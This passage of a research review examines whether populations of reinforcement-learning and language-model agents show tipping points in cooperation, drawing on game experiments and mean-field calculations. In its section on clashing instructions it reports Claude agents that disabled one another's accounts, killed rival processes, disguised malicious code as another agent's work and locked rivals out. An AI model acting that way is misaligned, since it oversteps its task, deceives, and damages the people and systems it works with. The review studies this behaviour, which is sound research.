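Deep reinforcement learners do not always respond to the parameters that matter in simpler models. In Zheng and colleagues' grid model with deep Q-networks, cooperation spread as the discount factor rose. The temptation to defect had little influence, so varying only the temptation would not have revealed the change.

The best-known experiment with deep learners measures conflict directly. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. The agents move around a small map and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition.

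Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and fired the tagging beam much less where apples were plentiful and time-outs were short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

The environment causes this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect has a threshold. The researchers did not test for an abrupt change, look for two outcomes at the same setting or check whether aggressive agents become peaceful when apples return. They did use cut-off values to classify agents as cooperative or defecting, but they chose these values themselves.

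Aggression probably stops once apples are plentiful enough. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing a rival brought no benefit, and even patient agents did not learn to attack. It is unknown whether aggression disappears suddenly or gradually as supply approaches that level.

In Gathering, patience had the opposite effect from the one in the grid models. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because aiming at a rival takes time now but yields extra apples later. A higher discount factor therefore favours whichever behaviour is rewarded later.

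Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, but less inclined to defect in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the difference would not show up in a payoff table. A threshold measured with small networks may not hold for larger ones.

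### A collapse during training

Deep learners can also change abruptly while their environment stays the same. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of agents in a similar apple game, except that the agents could destroy the resource. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 10% per step with more than four, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. With none nearby, no apple grows back until the next episode.

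For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents learned to find them and stopped using their beams, which seemed to bring no benefit. Then sustainability, measured as the average time within an episode at which agents collect apples, dropped suddenly. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

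The decline occurred during training while the map, the growth rule and the rewards all stayed the same, so it was not caused by crossing a threshold in the environment. Instead, training kept raising the agents' skill, which acted like a control parameter. The growth rule probably explains why the decline was so steep. Reducing a patch from five apples to two cuts the chance of regrowth by a factor of ten, so a small increase in harvesting can destroy the patch.

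Conflict between agents drove the recovery, which began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful. Each tagged agent left the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any one time and the apples could grow back. Sustainability and total rewards eventually rose slightly above their original levels, but peace, measured as the time agents spent untagged, kept declining. In a version without tagging, harvesting remained much less sustainable.

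An observer's conclusion therefore depends on the choice of order parameter. The share of time that agents spend untagged falls as they slide into conflict, while the resource recovers. Individual rewards alone would not show that the recovery depended on agents attacking one another.

The incentives also changed during training. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that tag with agents that do not, in groups with different numbers of each. After 500 episodes, all agents earned less when more of them did not tag. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by tagging, no matter how many others tagged, although average rewards were highest when seven agents did not tag. Incentives calculated from the agents' behaviour at one stage of training can therefore be wrong for another.

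### Crowding and kernel drift

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for thresholds in 19 environments, with 50 training runs in each. Agents on a square grid all try to reach the same goal. Each loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 when it arrives. The environments differ in grid width (8, 16, 24 or 32 squares) and in the share of squares that agents occupy (1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2). Yamaguchi did not run the largest grid at the highest density because it required too much computation. Group sizes range from 2 to 288 agents.

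The learners share one neural network and one store of past experience, although the paper calls them independent. Each agent's input includes a number identifying that agent, so agents can learn different roles. In Gathering, each agent had its own network.

Yamaguchi measured a success rate and a stability index. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index is based on agents' errors in predicting future rewards during training. The more these errors vary, the lower the index.

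Both measures were high on small, sparsely populated grids. On large or crowded grids, success fell almost to zero, a regime Yamaguchi calls "jammed". In a fragile regime between these two, coordination can repeatedly break down and recover during training. The paper describes the boundaries of this fragile regime as a sharp double "instability ridge".

The proposed cause is *kernel drift*, a change in what each agent faces as the others learn. For agent i, the probability of moving from situation s to situation s′ after action a is

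P_i(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, a_others) π(a_others | s),

where the sum covers all possible actions of the other agents, and π is the probability that they choose those actions. As they learn, π changes, so the same action by agent i has different consequences even if the rules of the game stay the same. For example, an agent may find a square free 90% of the time early in training but only half the time later, because others have learned to use it. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that changes of this kind invalidate the usual guarantees that a single reinforcement learner will settle on a good policy.

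Yamaguchi tested this explanation by removing the identifying numbers. Success then hardly varied with density, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift, which produces the regimes.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Without identifiers, agents all respond to the same situation in the same way, but they still change as they learn, so each still faces a changing environment. Removing the identifiers also prevents agents from learning separate roles, which could itself explain why coordination failed. This test used only the two smaller grids, with 25 runs per setting.

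The paper is also inconsistent about how much the errors vary. According to the main text, they vary least on small, sparse grids, where the agents coordinate well, but according to the appendix, they vary more on the two smaller grids than on the two larger ones. This inconsistency makes the errors difficult to use as a measure of drift.

The three regimes do not establish a threshold, because the method could produce them from a smooth decline. Yamaguchi used the 60th percentiles of the two measures across the 19 environments as a reference point. The ridges lie where the distance from this point is about 0.4. If both measures fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 across the environments, each reference value would be 0.6. The distance would then exceed 0.4 wherever both measures were above about 0.88 or below about 0.32, which would give three regimes and two boundaries without any abrupt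 change.

The tested densities are also too far apart to locate a sharp boundary. On the grid of width 24, the paper places the ridge at densities of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. The nearest tested densities are 0.0625 and 0.125, so the upper part of this range is interpolated.

Group size creates a further problem, because an episode counts as a success only if every agent reaches the goal. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the success rate would be 98% with 2 agents, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. The success rate could therefore fall almost to zero as groups grew, even if individual agents performed equally well. Episodes also end once the group's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which in a large group can happen before the last agents arrive. If this rule applied to test episodes too, large groups could fail however well they had learned.

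However, group size alone cannot explain whether coordination is stable. Coordination improved steadily during training with 16 agents on a grid of width 16, but repeatedly collapsed and recovered with 18 agents on a grid of width 24. Because the groups were almost the same size, the longer distances or the lower density probably contributed to the instability. These cycles occur over the course of training, so an average over its final quarter would hide them.

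The task gives agents no incentive to defect. Each agent earns the same reward for reaching the goal whether or not others arrive, and agents that have arrived no longer block anyone. When agents fail, it is because crowding or poor learning keeps them from coordinating. The study is therefore useful evidence that scale and density affect how well deep learners coordinate, but it provides little evidence about when agents with conflicting interests would stop cooperating.

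### The missing sweeps

Studies that test deep learners across finely spaced payoffs in games with a temptation to defect are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The closest is *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which varies exploration among agents on a grid. Its game has separate settings for the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S), each between 0 and 1, so it could be used to map the effects of payoffs in detail. But its agents only choose between cooperating and defecting, so the results may not carry over to games like Gathering, where agents also have to learn how to cooperate or defect.

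Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing groups of learning agents, has richer environments. In each scenario, newly trained agents meet a background population of other agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses a contest in which 26 entries played 51 scenarios. The paper labels each scenario with the demands it places on the agents, from a list of 16. These labels are useful for comparing the entries, but scenarios can differ in several demands at once, and each demand is either present or absent. No single quantity changes in small steps, so the results cannot show where a threshold lies.

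The gap exists partly because sweeps require a lot of training. A sweep of Gathering with 20 apple growth times, two kinds of starting agents and 50 runs of each combination would require 2,000 training runs, or 80 billion steps at 40 million steps per run.

A sweep across environments could test for bistability by starting with both peaceful and aggressive agents. Leibo and colleagues already produced both kinds by training some agents with plentiful apples and others with scarce apples. Both could then continue learning in the same intermediate environment. If each kind kept its original behavior even after much longer training, that environment would be bistable, and a temporary shortage could cause conflict that persists after the apples return.

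## Do populations of language-model agents have thresholds?

Experimenters have tested language-model agents in many social dilemmas, but usually at only a few settings. These agents also learn differently from reinforcement learners. In most of these experiments, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed after training. An agent can still adapt to what its prompt contains, such as a record of the last few rounds. A population can also change because agents copy successful strategies, or because an experimenter keeps the highest-earning strategies and drops the rest.

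### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent can have all the information it needs to adapt and still not adapt. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game with a sharp theoretical threshold. Six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, all agents keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it with probability p.

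Reaching the target requires an average contribution of 20 units per agent, which leaves each agent with an average of 20. If no one contributes, each agent keeps an expected 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk of loss. The two outcomes are equal at p = 0.5, so a group that maximised its expected payoff would contribute nothing if the risk were below 50% and an average of 20 units per agent if it were above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

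Huynh and colleagues ran ten games at each of 11 risk levels, with each group consisting of copies of one model. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, so they showed no sign of the threshold at 50%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this cost them money and helped nobody. When asked separately, three of the models could usually tell which strategy had the higher expected payoff, but they kept contributing the same amount.

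Changing the prompt affected contributions more than changing the risk did. The table shows contributions per agent with the original prompt and with a neutrally worded one that told agents to care only about their own payoff.

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
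| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, the Claude and Gemini agents went from contributing almost nothing to contributing a full share somewhere between no risk and 10% risk. GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution rose between 10% and 90% risk, but Huynh and colleagues tested no level in between, so the rise could be sudden or gradual. All six agents in each group were copies of one model with the same prompt. Such a group can shift all at once even if its members ignore one another, in which case the jump comes from the individual model rather than the population.

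The agents did respond to one another. When one model played with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in its contributions for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5%. The Claude and Gemini agents, for example, stopped contributing once it was clear that the group could not reach the target.

A single agent could make a mixed group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. The Qwen agent typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the other five each contribute exactly 20 units, the group's total is 118, just short of the target. Claude agents contributed almost 21 units each, enough for a group of them to make up the same shortfall. The game's rules set this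 threshold, and how easily a group reaches it depends on how much its members contribute beyond their exact shares.

### Changing the values of a community

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for tipping points in CIVA, a simulated community of 25 agents that all run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agents work in three factories and share the output. Each starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one a day and dies if it runs out. Agents can explore, give resources away, spend them to create a new member, propose merging two factories or attack another agent. An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is richer than the victim. If it succeeds, the victim dies and the attacker takes its resources. The agents talk to one another and remember the last three days.

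A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

C / (1 + exp(−0.3(n − 6)))

units a day, and the three capacities add up to 25. If the factories were equal and the agents spread out evenly, they would produce about 17 units a day but need 25. In a single merged factory, they would produce almost 25. A community that doesn't arrange a merger will therefore usually have to shrink.

Zhang and colleagues used short prompts to strengthen or weaken ten basic human values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. Their main measure is the average number of living agents during a run, divided by the starting number. When all agents received the same prompt, removing benevolence or the concern for security made the population shrink quickly. Encouraging agents to seek power kept it small. The prompt that removes benevolence tells agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being.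 This is close to an instruction to be hostile, although Zhang and colleagues stress that hostile behaviour emerged without further instructions.

The study then set the share of agents with a given prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Zhang and colleagues report that survival changed abruptly when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence or about 75% sought power, and they liken these changes to phase transitions.

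Five levels, 25 percentage points apart, are too few to establish a threshold. The paper's appendix also places the break for benevolence near 50%, and describes survival as close to zero once about half the agents seek power. It reports that the sweep used 15-agent communities, with three runs per level. Each level sets the probability that any one agent receives the prompt, so the number of agents with the prompt varies between runs. If the draws are independent, about a quarter of the runs labelled 25% would have either fewer than two or more than five agents with the prompt.

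A finer sweep would take a lot of compute. The whole study took 312 runs, 1.1 million requests to the models and 1.3 billion tokens. Testing a single value at 21 levels, with 50 runs at each level, would take 1,050 runs.

In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues looked for a fold bifurcation. They started communities with between 3 and 33 agents and estimated the average change in population at each size. The average change was zero at two sizes. The larger size is stable, so the population tends to return to it after small losses. The smaller size is unstable, and populations below it tend to die out. The difference between the two shows how many members a community at the larger size can lose and still recover.

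| Change to half of the agents | Distance between the two sizes | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence removed | 5.4 agents | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Desire for power removed | 11.2 agents | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Respect for tradition removed | 21.4 agents | 0.958 | 23 days |

The distances are better evidence of bistability than the sweep is of a threshold, but they don't support a fold near 25%. The larger stable population disappears at a fold, yet it still existed when half of the agents lacked benevolence. If the distance shrinks linearly from 19.0 to 5.4, it reaches zero when about 70% of agents lack benevolence. If it shrinks with the square root of the remaining gap to the threshold, as is typical near a fold, it reaches zero at about 54%. Communities may still collapse more often at 25%, because a smaller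 random loss can push them below the unstable size.

The method assumes that how a population changes next depends only on its current size. Ten well-fed agents that trust one another therefore count as the same state as ten starving agents after a series of attacks. The production formula also does not explain a minimum size, because with these settings every additional worker lowers output per worker. If small communities tend to die out, the cause must be something else, perhaps attacks or too many agents crowding into one factory.

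The autocorrelations in the table measure how closely the population's deviation from its average on one day matches its deviation on the next. A value near 1 means that deviations fade slowly, as expected from critical slowing down near a fold. The last column uses these values to calculate how long a deviation would take to shrink to 37% of its original size if it shrank by the same fraction each day.

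The values rise as the distance shrinks, which fits the theory. But the runs lasted only 50 or 100 days, and three of the four recovery times are longer than 50 days. In such short runs, a slow trend can also push the autocorrelation close to 1, and communities that start at different sizes will often follow such a trend as they grow or shrink towards the stable size. The study also compares separate sets of communities whose parameters stay fixed. None moved towards a threshold during a run, so the measurements do not show that rising autocorrelation would have given advance warning of a collapse.

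Population size is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a community can shrink without any increase in conflict. Agents without a desire for power betrayed one another less, but their communities were more fragile. In the logs, they opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand.

The direction of the effects is more reliable than the position of any threshold. Removing benevolence also harmed communities of 100 agents, and a model from Mistral showed similar patterns, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

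### Selfish share and group size

Experiments take much less computing if a model writes each strategy once, as a program that then plays without the model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models for both group-serving and selfish strategies, first described in words and then turned into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games. The programs played for 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, with 200 random groups for every mixture tested. A program can react to how many others cooperated, but its code doesn't change.

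In a public goods game, where contributions are doubled and shared equally, strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well when most of the strategies in a group were collective. Total payoffs collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. Payoffs for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did not collapse, and were fairly high even in groups where all the strategies were selfish.

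Conditional cooperation probably explains the collapse. In tests with four players, the typical collective strategy from Claude or GPT cooperated roughly when at least one of the three others had done so in the last round. Suppose that all collective strategies in a large group cooperate as long as a third of the others do, and that selfish strategies never cooperate. Cooperation then lasts if more than about a third of the strategies are collective, and otherwise ends after the first round. Real strategies have different cut-offs. The most demanding ones stop first, which can reduce cooperation below the cut-offs of others, so cooperation can collapse even when more than a third of the strategies are collective.

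This is the clearest sign of a threshold that arises from interaction between agents. However, Willis and colleagues report only the average payoff for each mixture. The distribution of payoffs across the 200 groups would show whether the groups split between two outcomes.

In a second game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes, so the threshold is again part of the rules. Claude's groups did well when only about 40% of their strategies were collective, because some of the selfish strategies contributed too. GPT's groups needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

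The third game involves a shared resource that regrows. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4, whatever the mix of strategies. In groups of 64, even all-collective groups earned a payoff only halfway between the lowest and highest possible. The same programs played at every group size, so the decline came from how they interacted and not from the model reasoning differently about large groups.

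Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude chosen by users with higher payoffs. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Payoffs are on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
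|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Half must contribute | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Larger groups did far worse in every game, but results from only two group sizes cannot show whether the decline is abrupt. In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. An agent gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

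Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can help cooperation. They used the payoffs from their mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven or eight.

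These two results are compatible. Agents that contribute less earn more than others in their group, so copying within a group spreads defection. Copying between groups can spread cooperation, because members of successful groups earn more. Adding groups of the same size strengthens this second effect, but making the groups larger weakens it, because large groups formed at random have similar mixtures of strategies and so earn similar amounts. The switch at seven or eight agents is a threshold for which model spreads, but a different model can win if copying depends only weakly on payoffs or if one of the five models is left out.

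### Scarcity

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed to survive. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a small grid, where they could gather food, trade and attack. They traded most when they needed an intermediate amount of food, which Pasichnyk compares to the psychological rule that people perform best under moderate stress.

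| Food needed per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of game | Trades per 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 turns | 1.8 and 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 turns | 2.0 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 turns | 4.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 turns | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 turns | 4.0 |

Much of the decline in trading at the highest pressure happened because the game ended early. When agents needed 7 units, they traded almost as often per turn as at the peak, but only one was still alive after 20 turns. Total attacks also fell steeply with scarcity, but the rate fell only from about 1.3 per turn at the lowest pressure to just under 1 at the highest. Agents fought even when food was easy to get, and only three or four of the 16 survived those games.

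The increase from 12 trades to 29 between the second and third levels could reflect a threshold or chance, because each of those levels was run only once. A configuration error repeated the lowest level, giving it two runs, and left the level of 3 untested.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) made work scarce instead of food in *The Energy Society*. Five agents, each running on a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions and spend it on every token they generate. An agent without energy shuts down until another donates some. Hansen and colleagues cut the number of available questions from 12 to 6 per round and ran each version five times.

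When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, with either 12 or 6 questions. The two larger models always ran out of energy, mainly because they generated more tokens and used more energy for each. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, smaller models donated to the larger ones, sometimes giving away so much that they shut down themselves. Under this goal, one of the small models shut down at least once in two of five runs with 12 questions and in three of five with 6.

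The shortage was also mild. There were six questions, more than one per agent, so the agents could have avoided competing by coordinating. A stronger test would offer fewer questions than agents.

In GovSim, a simulated fishery, language-model agents must limit their catch to keep the fish stock from collapsing. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extends GovSim so that agents can also write laws as short programs and vote on them. Five agents each need 7 fish per round for 12 rounds. The fish left after each catch double, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. Feeding all five agents takes 35 fish per round, so the rules put the break-even point at a capacity of 70.

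Rehm tested three settings, each with eight models and five runs per model. A community counts as surviving if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Survival is much lower in the second setting than in the first, and the break-even capacity lies between them. However, one setting above break-even and two below are too few to tell how steeply survival falls. Scarcity doesn't explain all the failures. Almost half of the communities without laws failed even though the lake could supply far more than they needed, and in the second setting, agents could have saved some of the early surplus to cover the later shortage. The benefit of laws under abundance is uncertain because it was no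 longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

In the third setting, a community without outside reserves could avoid starvation only by removing members. Agents often proposed this but rarely agreed to it. Across all three settings, laws whose preview named the victim passed 1.6% of the time. In a controlled test of one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the removal would happen later. A reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%, mostly without removals.

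The prompt's wording affected agents' votes far more when fish were scarce. Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal and added different short notes to the prompt, such as a reminder of their duty to the community. Across five of these versions, approval varied by at most 9 percentage points when fish were abundant, but by nearly 90 under the most severe scarcity. A threshold measured with one prompt may therefore move if a single sentence changes.

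### Agents with clashing instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on conflict in the strict sense, where agents attack or lock out rivals. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same machine for four hours to convert a program from Python to another language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew about the others at first.

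With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

How the conflicts ended depended strongly on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

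More capable models were not simply more peaceful, since in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out its rivals and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. A lockout is close to an absorbing state because agents that have lost access can do little to change the outcome, so whether it lasts depends on what the winner does.

The published comparison varies only the model, so it cannot reveal a threshold. Researchers could use the same set-up to look for one, for example by varying the number of agents or the share with permission to disable other accounts.

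In a separate experiment, Anthropic varied the number of agents building a computer game together from 10 to 80. The share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell as the group grew, and it fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents using newer models merged most of their changes. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding one another's files, while those using Sonnet 5 shared code and still merged most of it. The agents had a common goal, so the failures were due to poor coordination rather than conflict.

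### Thresholds, gradual decline or different models?

Differences between models are the best-supported result in these experiments. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in another shared fishery. Agents started with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture, and could learn from how well others did. When the fish grew back quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long communities lasted, and the starting norms explained only 2%. When the fish grew back slowly, the effect of the starting norms depended on the model. Communities of larger models lasted longer with altruistic norms, while those of smaller models collapsed early whatever their norms.

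Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine models play the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, each with 625 agents, and also found markedly different levels of cooperation between models. They compared the model that came closest to human behaviour with people who had played the same game. The average levels of cooperation were similar, but individual cooperation rates varied much less among the agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among the people (0.17).

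This similarity could produce sudden shifts without a collective threshold, because copies of one model may all stop cooperating at the same point. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time. People tend to stop at different points, so average cooperation may decline gradually unless they respond strongly to one another.

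Scripted partners can help separate the two explanations. If an agent still stops cooperating at the same parameter value when its partners are programmed to keep cooperating, the abrupt change comes from the model itself. If the agent keeps cooperating, the collapse in the original group probably depended on agents reacting to one another. Huynh and colleagues used such partners, but most models barely responded to risk, so cooperation did not collapse.

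The evidence for collective thresholds is therefore suggestive at best. The collapse near 40% in the public goods game of Willis and colleagues has a plausible mechanism, and the CIVA communities seem to have two long-run outcomes, but neither study shows a jump at a well-measured value. The scarcity experiments tested too few settings, too far apart, to establish a gradual decline either. A change of model or prompt is likely to alter the result, so anyone who deploys such agents should repeat the tests after each change.

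## Can a threshold be calculated before the population is run?

Repeating a full parameter sweep after every change of model or prompt would take a lot of computing. A calculation could replace most of those runs if a single agent's behaviour is enough to predict that of many. Language-model agents suit this approach because a researcher can put the same agent in exactly the same situation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person.

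The researcher describes a social situation to one agent, for example that 6 of its 10 partners cooperated in the last round, and records how often it cooperates. Repeating this for every situation gives the agent's *response*. A mean-field calculation applies this response to the whole population. If a share x of agents cooperates in one round, a share F(x) cooperates in the next, where F is the measured response. The share stays constant when F(x) = x, which on a plot is where the response curve crosses the diagonal. To find a threshold, the researcher measures the response at different values of a control parameter and looks for the value at which a stable crossing disappears.

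As an illustration, suppose the response is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − h))).

An agent cooperates half the time when a share h of the others cooperates, and s sets how steeply its cooperation rises around that point. A stronger temptation to defect would probably raise h. The table shows where a gentle curve (s = 3) and a steep one (s = 10) cross the diagonal.

| h | Gentle curve: only crossing | Steep curve: cooperative state | Steep curve: unstable point | Steep curve: defecting state |
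|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 27% | 97.8% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 65% | 21% | 95.5% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 17% | none | none | 0.1% |

With the gentle curve, cooperation declines gradually as h rises. The steep curve crosses the diagonal three times until h reaches about 68%, where the upper two crossings meet and vanish in a fold. Below that value, the outcome depends on the initial level of cooperation. At h = 60%, a population that starts at 70% cooperation moves to 73%, 79% and 87% in the next three rounds, while one that starts at 65% falls to 62%, 56% and 39%.

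Errors in the measured response carry over to the threshold. If the measured curve is 2 percentage points too high near the fold, the calculated threshold is 70% instead of 68%. An error of that size is quite likely with 200 trials per situation.

### Measuring more than the first move

An agent's first move can be a badly misleading guide to what its population will do. Flint and colleagues gave agents points for choosing the same word as their partner, then compared the agents' first choices with the words their populations settled on. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his". Yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". In another case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

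The difference comes from how agents react to experience. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, which allows 1,365 memories when there are two words. For each memory, Flint and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigns to each word. Simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities behaved much like the language models and required far less computation.

The mean-field equation then tracks the share of agents with each memory. In most cases, it showed that either only one word was stable or both were, in which case the sizes of their basins of attraction determined which one won. For one pair of words, it showed that neither consensus was stable, which explained why large Llama populations often failed to agree. These predictions hold only for populations large enough that the same word wins every time.

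### Predicting a cascade on a network

In that game, partners meet at random, so all agents face similar situations. On a social network, some agents have three contacts and others have a hundred. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether this matters when agents decide whether to share a post. All their agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. In the prompt, they told each agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. Two of the four posts opposed migration, one supported defunding the police and one supported the right to own a gun.

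The response, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 queries for each combination of post, m and k, using 147 values of k between 1 and 155.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared with a probability of at most 1%, whatever the post. When 20 of 100 had, the fraction was the same, but the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The number alone doesn't explain sharing either. For the gun post, an agent shared 82% of the time when 1 of its 3 contacts had, compared with at most 1% when 2 of 10 had. Agents with more contacts generally needed a smaller fraction of them to have shared before they were more likely than not to share. This fraction was about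 30% for agents with 20 contacts and about 10% for agents with 152.

The measurements don't explain why the model reacts this way. It may treat 20 supporters, but not 2, as a sign of popularity, especially when prompted to maximise engagement.

Well-connected agents also get more chances to share, because an agent that has declined decides again whenever another contact shares. If the probability were only 1% each time, an agent would have shared with a probability of 2% after two decisions but 18% after twenty. The probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

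F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

A cascade starts with a random share of agents, called the seed, who share the post from the beginning. Let ρ be the seed share and q the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)A(q),

where A(q) is the average probability that an agent outside the seed shares if each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. The average gives more weight to agents with many contacts, because more links lead to them. A small seed produces a small cascade if the curve on the right crosses the diagonal at a low value of q. A larger seed lifts the curve, and when the low crossing vanishes in a fold, the cascade jumps to most of the network. The *tipping seed* is the smallest seed that leads at least half of the agents to share.

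The table compares tipping seeds calculated from the full response with those from an averaged response, which depends only on the fraction of contacts that have shared. It covers two networks, a random one with an average of five contacts per agent and one with a similar average but a few hubs that have very many contacts.

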